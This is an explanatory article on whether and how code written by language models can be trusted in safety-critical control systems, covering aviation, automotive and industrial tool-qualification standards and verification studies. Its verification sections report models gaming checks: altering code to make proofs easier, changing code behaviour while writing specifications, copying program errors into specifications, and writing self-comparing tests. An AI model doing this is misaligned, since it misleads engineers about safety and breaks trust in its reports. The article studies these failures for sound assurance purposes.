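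A shorter test can miss shared failures and make a system look far more reliable than it is. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no shared failure. An engineer who took that as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate about three failures in ten billion hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

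## What safety standards ask of a code-writing tool

Testing alone cannot show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so safety standards also regulate how a team develops and checks its software. They treat a language model that writes control code as a development tool, like a compiler, and give independent checking far more weight than repeatability. A team that fully checks the model's code generally needs no special evidence about the model. To skip some of those checks, the team must first show that it can trust the model, a process called tool qualification.

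### When a tool needs qualification

If a model mistakenly writes `level > 90` for the tank rule, the mistake reaches the plant only if nobody catches it. When a colleague compares the line with the requirement and tests a reading of exactly 90, the team does not depend on the model being right. If the team skips that check because the model is usually right, it needs evidence that the model is at least as reliable as the colleague's check.

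FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), guidance from the US aviation regulator, reduces this reasoning to three questions:

- Could the tool put an error into the aircraft's software, or miss one that is already there?
- Will the tool's output go without the checks that the software standard normally requires?
- Does the tool remove, reduce or automate a step in the standard?

A tool needs qualification only if all three answers are yes.

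The rules are stricter for tools that write code than for tools that check it, because a code generator can put an error into the product, whereas a testing tool can only miss an error that came from somewhere else. The rules classify a tool by its effect rather than its name. For example, some test tools add measuring instructions to a program and remove them afterwards. If nobody checks the program again, the FAA does not accept such a tool as a checking tool, because it might have changed something else in the program.

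Checking a tool's output can replace qualifying the tool, even for a compiler, which produces the code that runs on the aircraft. Typical aerospace projects don't qualify their compilers, according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an information paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish the standards. Instead, the project team tests the compiled program, and those tests cover errors introduced by the compiler as well as those made elsewhere in development.

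### Aircraft: DO-178C and DO-330

DO-178C (2011), the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) sets out the standard's three criteria for tools, and *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, gives the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs).

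| Criterion | What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Automates a check, and the team uses the result to drop some other step as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Could miss an error, but the team claims nothing beyond the check itself | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

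A program that checks code against a coding standard comes under criterion 3. An analysis tool would come under criterion 2 if the team also used its clean result to justify skipping some tests.

A companion document, DO-330, sets the objectives for each tool qualification level, with 76 for TQL-1 and 14 for TQL-5. The Forum for Aeronautical Software gives the example of a TQL-1 tool that turns diagrams into Level A source code, which nobody then reviews against the diagrams. A language model that turned English requirements into unreviewed Level A code would also fall under TQL-1.

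DO-330 divides the work of qualifying a tool between the tool's user and its developer (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*). The user defines what the tool has to do and tests it where it will run. The developer supplies plans, requirements, design and test evidence for the tool itself. For a hosted model, the AI company would therefore have to take part.

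Even a willing company would struggle, because nobody derived the model's weights from a list of requirements. EASA (2026) makes the related point in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* that requirements may not fully describe how a system that learns from data behaves. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres has an interest in that conclusion because he works for Astra Labs, which offers software for tracking and reviewing AI output, but the conclusion is hard to dispute for TQL-1.

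TQL-5 looks more achievable because it requires no evidence about how the tool was developed. A model that reviews code, rather than writing it, might qualify at that level if the team could specify which errors it must find and then show that it finds them. Showing this would be difficult, but the team could do it without the AI company's help.

DO-330 also has a section on qualifying a tool by its service history. A hosted model that its provider replaces after two months has little time to accumulate that history.

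A team can avoid qualifying a code generator by checking its output. Pothon explains that the team then has to do all of the testing, whereas a qualified generator may allow it to claim credit for some. Under DO-178C, then, an unqualified language model can save time on drafting code but doesn't reduce the testing.

### Cars: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains how the level is calculated. The team scores how often the situation arises (up to 4), how badly it could hurt someone (up to 3) and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (up to 3), then adds the scores. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Brake failure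 in ordinary traffic could plausibly score the full 10.

Under Part 8 of the standard, the team first determines a tool's impact. A tool that cannot possibly introduce an error or miss one is TI1 and needs no qualification. Every other tool is TI2, including any model that writes code for the vehicle. The team then judges how likely it is to prevent or catch the tool's errors, taking into account later reviews and tests.

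| Confidence that the team will prevent or catch the tool's errors | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High (TD1) | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Needed |
| Low (TD3) | TCL3 | Needed |

The name "tool confidence level" is confusing, because TCL3 is the level for tools whose errors are most likely to slip through.

ISO 26262 lists four ways to qualify a tool: past use, an assessment of how its developer built it, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. For ASIL D, it recommends the last two more strongly. A language model was not developed to a safety standard, so only validation remains of those two. The team would have to specify what the model must do and test it on a wide range of requests. By the calculation in the previous section, 59 independent requests without a failure would support a success rate of only 95%.

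### Industrial machines: IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. Part 3 of IEC 61508 puts the tools that developers use into three classes. Ibrahim and Durak write in a workshop paper that a T1 tool generates no output in the executable code; a text editor is the usual example. T2 tools help to test or verify the software, so they can miss a fault but not create one. The output of a T3 tool contributes to the executable code, directly or indirectly. Because indirect contributions count, retyping a language model's code by hand would not make the model a T1 tool. The European rail software standards use the same three classes.

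Unlike the aircraft and car schemes, this classification does not depend on whether anyone checks the tool's output. A model that writes control code is T3 even if people review every line. Checking matters later, when the team assesses how much it relies on the tool, how the tool could fail and what would limit the damage. For a T3 tool, the team also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, the team needs effective measures to control failures caused by the tool's faults. The team must requalify each new version of the tool, although evidence from an earlier version can count towards this.

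### The same braking code under each scheme

Suppose a model writes code that brakes a vehicle when it gets too close to an obstacle. In one project, an independent engineer reviews all the code against the requirements, and the team completes every check the standard requires. In another, the team runs a few simulations and relies on the model for the rest.

| Scheme | Full independent verification | No full verification |
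|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level A (an aircraft's wheel brakes) | No qualification | Criterion 1, TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D (a car's emergency brake) | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: qualification by the strongest methods |
| IEC 61508 (a factory vehicle) | T3, with verification as a measure against the tool's faults | T3, with evidence about the tool or other effective measures still missing |

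For current models, the approach in the right-hand column is barely feasible. Any team can take the approach in the left-hand column, but it requires a lot of work. GPT-4's 20 braking programs passed all their tests in the first Volvo study, but that would fall far short of full verification of aircraft code. For the source code alone, Pothon says a team must establish that it implements the detailed requirements and nothing else, fits the planned architecture, and follows the coding standard. The team must also address the code's longest possible running time, its memory use and its arithmetic accuracy.

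According to the standard's supporting material, quoted in Pothon's *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (2012), independence is meant to stop one misreading of the requirements from getting into both the design and the check. One person may write the detailed requirements and either the code or the tests, as long as somebody else writes the other.

The committee's reasoning about people also applies to a model that writes both a program and its tests. In PLCWorld, GPT-5.5 misread a gripper's sensor in a program and again in the properties for verifying it, and the program passed. Seres gives a cruder example, a generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading to a temperature. The test gets the "expected" temperature by calling the same function, so it compares the function with itself and can never fail. A reviewer who looked only at the list of passed tests would not notice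 the flaw.

Pothon describes using a second code generator to provide the check. Both generators work from the same design, and a checker compares their code. The generator whose code goes into the aircraft needs no qualification. The second generator and the checker together need TQL-5, instead of the TQL-1 that a single unchecked generator would need at Level A. The two generators must be unlikely to make the same error, which rules out shared libraries, for example.

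Two language models would have trouble meeting that condition. Their training data probably overlaps, and Ron and colleagues found that faulty programs by different coding agents often failed on the same inputs. The arrangement is also contentious for ordinary tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software could not reach a consensus and dropped the subject, so Pothon presents the arrangement as his own view.

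### Whether a tool must be deterministic

DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified. On the strict reading, a tool is deterministic if the same input always produces exactly the same output. A language model on an ordinary shared server doesn't meet this definition even at temperature zero, but one on a server with batch-invariant arithmetic can, as long as nobody changes the set-up.

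The FAA thought the strict reading "often too restrictive". Its wider reading requires the team to be able to establish that the output is correct. A tool counts as deterministic if all possible variations of its output from a given input are correct. The FAA's order gives the example of a drawing tool that stores each diagram as tables. The user can't control the sequence of the rows, which affects the output, but the team can still establish that the output is correct.

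Even the wider reading is hard to meet, as the tank rule shows. Suppose a model writes `level >= 90` on some days and `not level < 90` on others. The two differ only when the sensor fails, so whether both are correct depends on whether the requirements cover that case. If the model also writes `level > 90` once in a hundred runs, it does not meet the wider reading. No number of successful runs would be enough, because the team would have to show that every program the model might write is correct.

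However, the FAA kept the strict reading for tools that affect the final executable image, the file that goes into the aircraft. A model that writes source code affects that file, so the strict reading would seem to apply. But the order then refers more narrowly to generating the image, so the strict reading might apply only to compilers and similar tools. The wider reading more plausibly applies to a model that drafts test cases.

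It is less clear how much of the rule still applies today. DO-178C replaced the old section on tools with the three criteria, and the detailed guidance moved to DO-330. Pothon explains the new section without mentioning determinism, but this is weak evidence that the rule was dropped, since it could have moved to DO-330 too. The FAA's reading was an interpretation of DO-178B, and the agency has since revised its order in *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), which applies to both versions of the standard. Anyone who wants to qualify a tool with variable output should settle early with the certification authority whether the rule applies. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 classify tools by their role, their impact and the chance of catching their errors, not by whether they produce the same output each time.

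Whether or not a formal rule requires determinism, a deterministic tool takes much less work to qualify. If it handles a test input correctly once, it will do so again under the same conditions. A tool whose output varies may fail on the next run, so each input has to be tested many times. To show with 95% confidence that such a tool succeeds at least 95% of the time on each of 1,000 test inputs, a team would need to run every input 59 times, or 59,000 runs in all, without a failure.

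Determinism is not enough, though. Greedy decoding that writes `>` every time satisfies the strict reading. In the workshop slides *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026) objects that AI results are always probabilistic and therefore fit qualification poorly. Batch-invariant servers show that "always" is too strong. He also asks how the developer trained the model, how many errors it misses or wrongly reports, and whether anyone can explain how it reached a result. These questions are harder to answer, and they apply equally to a model that never varies.

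### Whether repeatability matters once the program is saved

There is a good argument that certification can ignore repeatability. DO-178C does not prescribe a development method. In *Explicate '78*, part of a joint FAA and NASA project to spell out the standard's unstated reasoning, Holloway (2015) finds that the standard rests on showing that the software is correct with respect to its requirements. If a saved program is shown to be correct in this sense, it doesn't matter what else the model might have written. Two human programmers given the same requirements would also write different code, and nobody requires their code to match.

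Pothon adds that many tool errors have no effect on safety. If a code generator crashes, it produces no program. If it writes invalid code, the compiler rejects the code. If it gets a comment wrong or creates an unused variable, the program still does its job. An error matters only when the output departs from the tool's input and no later step catches the error. Much of the textual variation in the repetition experiments was harmless in this sense.

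The argument holds for a program that the team has fully verified and will not generate again. Critics reply that real projects seldom meet both conditions, because reviewers get tired, verification is never complete, and maintenance leads teams to generate the code again.

Tired reviewers can miss errors, and repeatability does little to prevent this. It would save them a second reading when a regenerated file is identical to the one they already reviewed, but it would not help them spot a wrong operator on the first reading.

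Incomplete verification is a more serious problem, because programs that pass the same tests may still behave differently, as Dristi and Dwyer found. The remedy is better checking, since a repeatable model would produce the same undetected fault each time.

Repeatability matters more where the requirements leave a gap. Holloway notes that DO-178C assumes the requirements cover everything needed for safety. When developers add a requirement of their own, they have to send it back to the engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system, who check it for new dangers. If a model writes code that keeps the pump off until the level falls to 85%, it has in effect added such a requirement. If the next run leaves that out or uses 80%, the safety engineers have to start again, even when every version is reasonable.

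For maintenance, DO-178C requires the team to archive what it would need to duplicate, regenerate, retest or modify the software. Pothon remarks that regenerating software seems difficult without the source code. A team that archives the source file can do all four tasks without the model.

EASA lists a new version of a tool among the changes that a change impact analysis has to cover. This analysis is a written account of what a change affects and what the team must check again. If an engineer edits two lines of a saved program, the analysis can concentrate on those lines and whatever depends on them, but most of the earlier evidence may be unusable if a new model rewrites all 400 lines.

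Exact repeatability would not solve this problem, because it guarantees the same program only for the same prompt, and the prompt usually changes during maintenance. Even a deterministic model may rewrite the whole program in response to one new sentence in the prompt. Keeping the source file and making small edits to it protects the earlier evidence better than any model setting.

A team that saves the generated program must still describe how it used the model. DO-178C requires the team to define its use of a code generator in its plans, whether or not it qualifies the generator. The committee thought such tools too critical to leave out, though Pothon reports the objection that describing them is pointless when the team verifies the output anyway. The plans should also cover the effects of the tool's options, which for a language model would presumably include the effort level and, where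 the provider still lets users set it, the temperature.

### What regulators and standards bodies propose for AI tools

Different rules apply to AI that runs inside a machine and AI that writes the machine's ordinary code. A braking program made of `if` statements contains no AI, even if a language model wrote all of it, so the usual software standard applies. A neural network that decides when to brake is AI running in the vehicle, so its makers need evidence about its training data and its behaviour in use. Most of the new documents cover AI that runs inside the machine.

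| Document | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed rules on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) | AI in aviation systems | Published in November 2025 |
| EASA's AI concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | AI in aviation systems, including advanced automation | Published in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | AI in aeronautical products | In June 2026, planned for the end of the year |
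| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 22440 | Functional safety and AI, with an appendix on AI tools | Draft in June 2026 |

The draft of ISO/IEC 22440 is the closest match for a code-writing model. According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling*, the closing part of Charrier's slides, the draft's Appendix C covers the classification and qualification of AI tools. The draft could change before publication, so teams should not base their plans on it yet.

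According to EASA's announcement (2026), the concept paper extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human present. The proposed rules concern data-driven AI-based systems, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the rulemaking.

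EASA states its position on tools most plainly in a September 2026 paper presented to aviation regulators from Asia and the Pacific. It proposes that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in safety-related work without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The FAA applied the same logic to conventional tools in 2003, and EASA does not mention determinism in this passage. The paper is meant for discussion and is not binding, and it leaves each field of aviation to work out its own test.

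Charrier, who works for the software company Wind River, reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 at a London workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. He wrote in his slides that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard is updated. The slides are marked as work in progress and give one engineer's view. In practice, his advice is much the same as EASA's, provided the human actually verifies the output.

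EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust an AI system too much. The warning concerns people who work with AI systems in operation, but it also applies to code review. An engineer who approves 2,000 generated lines in an afternoon has not verified them as a safety standard requires.

Seres recommends labelling everything a model produces and recording whether anyone has reviewed it. The exemption from qualification depends on checking every output, and a team can't show it has done this if it has lost track of which files came from the model.

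## Checking each generated program

A team does not need a repeatable model if it checks every program before using it. The model generates a program, and software checks it against a written specification. The team rejects or repairs any program that fails, and saves each program that passes, along with the evidence that it passed. Weiss and colleagues call this pattern generate-and-check, and their C-to-Rust translator follows it. If the check is good enough to catch bad programs, variation between runs leads to extra attempts rather than faults in the plant.

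### The tank rule from requirement to saved file

Suppose the requirement is to stop the pump at 90% or above, restart it at 85% or below, and otherwise leave it as it is. An engineer turns this into three properties that must hold after every scan:

1. If the level is 90 or more, the pump is off.
2. If the level is 85 or less, the pump is on.
3. If the level is from 86 to 89, the pump is in the same state as before the scan.

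The model then writes this code:

```python
if level > 90:
    pump = OFF
elif level <= 85:
    pump = ON
```

The level has 101 possible values, and the pump was either on or off before the scan, which makes 202 cases. A checking program tries them all and finds one failure, at a level of 90 with the pump running. Neither condition is true in that case, so the pump stays on and breaks property 1. Engineers call a failing case a counterexample. Someone changes `>` to `>=`, all 202 cases pass, and the team saves the file.

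The check covers long runs as well as single scans. Between scans, the program stores only whether the pump is on, and the check covers both states, so every scan in a long run is a case that has already passed. Programs that store more have too many cases to check this way, so engineers use solvers instead.

All three properties are necessary, because a pump that never runs satisfies the first.

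The repair step also needs rules about what the model may change. A model that can edit the specification could pass by changing property 1 to "more than 90". *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) prevents this by checking the specification against the requirement and freezing it before the model writes any code. A model can also change the code when it should only add specifications or proof annotations. In an example from *DafnyPro* (2026), a model that was supposed to add only proof annotations to a loop also changed where the loop starts, which made the proof easier. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models that were writing specifications changed the behaviour of the code in 246 of 2,727 functions. Comparing the files before and after each step would expose both kinds of change.

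One round of feedback often provides most of the benefit. When the system built by Weiss and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, one round raised the share of files it could translate within five tries from 69% to 78%, and three more rounds added only one percentage point. Feedback also made the choice of model less important. GPT-4o mini succeeded about 50% more often than Phi-4, a small open-weight model, on a single try without feedback, but only 13% more often with feedback.

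NASA engineers used a similar check when the language model Claude planned two drives for the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover followed Claude's waypoints for 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), engineers first ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers made minor changes, for example where ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples more clearly. The engineers checked the plan they were going to send, so it did not matter whether Claude would have planned the same route twice. But each plan was for a single drive over known terrain, and the rover's existing software still did the driving. A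 generated pump program is itself the control software, and it has to handle years of readings that nobody can simulate in advance.

### FORGE: three verifiers for generated Java

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, which applies generate-and-check to whole controllers. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the program in Java, other software derives formal models from it, and three verification tools check those models. The developer never has to read the models.

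The derivation works only if the code has a predictable structure, so FORGE restricts the Java that the model may write. Each controller has one `step` method made of nested `if` statements. The outer level selects the current operating mode, and the inner level lists the possible mode changes in order of priority. Every condition must have a name. The rules forbid several compact forms of modern Java because the extraction software could not translate them reliably. Safety engineers have long used restricted languages such as MISRA C, though usually to make programs behave predictably when they run.

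The model writes the code in five stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic, and the developer can review each stage. FORGE then compiles the program, checks the style rules and confirms that every requirement has some code assigned to it. Next it converts the Java into a state machine, a diagram of modes and the events that lead from one to another. The three verifiers look for different faults:

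- Dafny checks that each change of mode meets its contract, a statement of what must be true before and after it.
- FDR4 searches the state machine for deadlocks, where the controller accepts no further events, and for endless internal loops.
- Isabelle, a theorem prover, checks that certain conditions always hold and that every mode has at least one operation available.

A final audit rejects empty properties, such as a contract that consists only of the word "true". When a check fails, FORGE translates the failure into a correction that points to the relevant lines of Java, and the model edits the program.

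| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Small ground robot | Underwater vehicle | Robot that searches for gas leaks |
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| First drafts that passed every check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs with feedback that passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Versions needed | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |

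The five runs for each controller failed different checks, but all ended with a verified program. Each run took between about one and 15 minutes, excluding the time the model spent writing.

The first drafts were probably better than the result of zero in 30 suggests. All ten SRanger drafts had a naming clash with the reserved word `clock`, and all ten Chemical Detector drafts failed to compile. Neither problem shows that the control logic was wrong. In the runs with feedback, at least three of the five first drafts of the Chemical Detector compiled, so the model may have received slightly different instructions in the two experiments.

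A further experiment gives better evidence that the verifiers matter. Wei and colleagues ran the process 15 more times but hid the verifiers' results from the model, so it stopped editing once the code compiled and converted cleanly. All 15 programs failed at least one verifier. Six failed only Dafny, two failed only Isabelle, and none failed only FDR4.

Some of the repairs satisfied a verifier without making the robot safer. The Chemical Detector has a final mode in which it does nothing because its work is finished. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle could not complete its proof because the mode had no operation. The model had to add an idle step, although the original behaviour was harmless.

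The more serious limitation is that FORGE derives the Dafny contracts from the Java itself. If the model wrote `level > 90` by mistake, the contract would probably contain the same condition, and the proof would succeed. The requirement check can find missing code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it can't find incorrect code. A pass therefore shows that a controller is consistent and won't get stuck, but someone still has to compare its thresholds with the requirements.

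Nobody has proved that the extracted models mean the same as the Java code, and none of the conversion software is qualified under DO-178C or IEC 61508. Wei and colleagues list what else certification would need: evidence about the development process, validated requirements, independent checking, version control, and a review of the complete safety argument. They describe FORGE's output as evidence that an engineer should review before relying on it. They tested only one language model, and all three controllers came from the same family of robotics research.

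### Fault rates across three generations of C++

*The Illusion of Safety* tests how consistently faults recur when a model writes the same program again. Three open-weight models each wrote three C++ programs for each of 851 contest problems, with temperature and top-p both set to 1. The researchers discarded responses without usable code and compared the remaining 7,223 programs with 1,695 that people had written for the same problems.

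The generated programs were checked with sanitizers and with ESBMC, a bounded model checker. Sanitizers are extra instructions that a compiler adds to a program to report errors, such as writing outside a block of memory, while the program runs its tests. ESBMC searches, without running the program, for any input that would cause an error. It follows each loop for a limited number of rounds, in this case ten.

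| Author | Flagged by sanitizers, overall | Sanitizers, lowest and highest set | Flagged by ESBMC, overall | ESBMC, gap between lowest and highest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.6% | 8.2–8.9% | 52.2% | 2.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.6% | 8.5–10.3% | 53.7% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 9.8% | 9.5–10.0% | 64.7% | 7.6 points |
| People (two sets) | 2.6% | 2.2–3.0% | 60.1% | 0.3 points |

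The sanitizer percentages are shares of the programs that compiled, and the ESBMC percentages are shares of those on which it reached a verdict.

Each model's fault rate, as measured by the sanitizers, hardly changed between sets, but the model may have got different problems wrong each time. An engineer can use the rate to estimate how many programs will be rejected, but still has to check each one.

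The two checks gave opposite results on whether people or models write safer code. After allowing for differences between problems and for test results, the odds of a sanitizer error were about twice as high for generated code as for human-written code, but the odds of an ESBMC error were a quarter lower. ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs, and many of its counterexamples used inputs that the contest rules exclude. The sanitizer result is therefore better evidence of actual faults, although sanitizers detect only errors that the tests trigger.

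Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. ESBMC cleared 99 programs in which the sanitizers had found an error. One of these programs counted loop iterations in a variable that overflows after about two billion iterations, but ESBMC had checked only ten. The researchers had turned off the option that reports unfinished loops, which would have prevented such a program from getting a clean result.

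The checker, ESBMC, was not fully repeatable. Two runs with the same settings disagreed on 537 programs because a busy computer completes less of the search before the 60-second limit. A team that saves a verification result should save the time limit, loop bound and tool version with it.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof is valid only under its assumptions. The 202-case check was based on the assumption that the sensor always delivers a whole number from 0 to 100. It therefore misses the "not a number" reading from a failed sensor, and that reading leaves a running pump on. The engineer would have to add a fourth property for that case, and the check cannot show that this property is missing.

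In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Their tool looks for such gaps by having one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the original requirement. Another model then compares this translation with the requirement.

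The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. They scored it by averaging the share of correct specifications it accepted and the share of wrong ones it rejected. The tool scored 88% to 93%, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both the requirement and the specification. Most of the gain over a better-informed single model came from accepting more correct specifications. In the language Lean, the tool rejected 88% of the wrong ones, while the better-informed model rejected 96%. The tool could help an engineer review a specification but not replace the review.

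A model that writes both the code and the specification may make the same mistake in both, as happened with the gripper program in PLCWorld. In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) found a similar case in a restaurant's payment system. The code and the emulator used to audit it contained the same misreading, so the audit could not detect the error.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a faulty program leads a model to write a wrong specification. They gave three models the requirements for contest problems along with 903 incorrect C programs, and asked for specifications without mentioning that the programs were wrong. Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the fault. GPT-5.5's specifications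 let 33 of the 903 programs pass, and in 27 of those cases the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification.

That is a low rate of false passes, but the checks also rejected most correct programs. When GPT-5.5 was given both the requirement and the program, the proof succeeded for only 25% of the 500 correct programs, so a failed proof is weak evidence that a program is wrong.

Writing the specification without looking at the code avoids copying its mistakes, but it makes the proof harder. GPT-5.5's success rate on correct programs fell from 37% when given only the code to 10% when given only the requirement and the function's inputs and outputs, because a specification that mirrors the code is easy to prove. These tests ran with the models' reasoning turned off, so current models in normal use may do better. A person can also write the properties independently, though this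 was slow in the Scania study.

The proof usually doesn't cover timing or hardware. The tank check treats each scan as instantaneous and assumes that the pump responds to commands. A scan that takes too long, a relay that sticks or a sensor that reads two points low can make the tank overflow even if the program is fully verified.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, recommends monitoring the running system when proofs depend on incomplete models. For the tank, a separate device could read its own sensor and cut the power if the pump is still running when the level reaches 92%. This protects against faults missing from the specification, as long as the device itself is correct. The backup sensors at Taum Sauk were such a safeguard, but they did not stop the pumps in time. Ferrando notes that certification rules would have to change before evidence from such monitors could count alongside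 traditional verification.

### When the requirement or the model changes

If the plant lowers the stopping level from 90% to 88%, an engineer who kept the program changes one number in the code and adjusts properties 1 and 3. The 202 cases then run again in a fraction of a second. If the engineer asks a model for a new program instead, the same check works and takes no longer. But other evidence, such as a colleague's review, timing measurements on the real controller and trials with the pump, was gathered on the old program. Most of that evidence may still apply after a one-number edit, but it doesn't carry over to a new program.

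*Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a change to a program's source, its compiler, the software it runs on or the assumptions can leave old evidence valid, uncertain or void. A team should therefore archive the compiler and its settings with the source, because a new compiler can undermine the evidence even when the source is unchanged.

Proofs are particularly sensitive to changes in how code is organised. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) rewrote short programs in ways that provably kept their behaviour, then tested the original proofs, unchanged, on the new versions. When the rewrite moved part of a program into a separate function, 4% of the hand-written proofs still worked, as did 13% to 27% of those written by three specialised models. Simply adding the new function's name to the proof fixed 109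 of the 139 failures the researchers tried to repair this way.

Proofs also vary when a model generates them again. When a model produced several valid proofs of the same program, the proofs differed in which rewrites broke them in 54% to 71% of tasks, depending on the model. A team may therefore get a sturdy or a fragile proof by chance, and both look equally good at first.

Some software engineers argue that teams should stop keeping generated code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the specification and rebuilding the code from it, much as programmers rebuild machine code from source. Reviewers would audit the specification instead of the program. In *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026), a model wrote ten programs from a fixed specification for each of two small tasks, pricing and authorisation, and all 20 passed. Ten passes out of ten support only the claim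 that the success rate for each task is at least 74%.

This approach suits software with a complete specification and fully automatic checks, but control software seldom has both. Much of the evidence about a pump program comes from testing its timing and its effect on real equipment, and those tests must be repeated when the program is rebuilt. The comparison with machine code is also imperfect, because a compiler follows fixed rules, while a model may fill gaps in the specification differently each time.

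Changing a requirement can break something that worked before, even when the specification is detailed. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this happened in 8 of 72 cases. Four of the eight involved the most complete specifications, but that is too few to show that those specifications made the problem worse. A team has to rerun the old checks along with the new ones, whether it edits the code or regenerates it.

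FORGE's developers store each accepted Java program, and a script can rebuild the formal models from it and verify them again without a language model. They can therefore repeat every check even if the provider withdraws Claude Opus 4.8. They would need a new language model only to write new code, which would go through the same verifiers.
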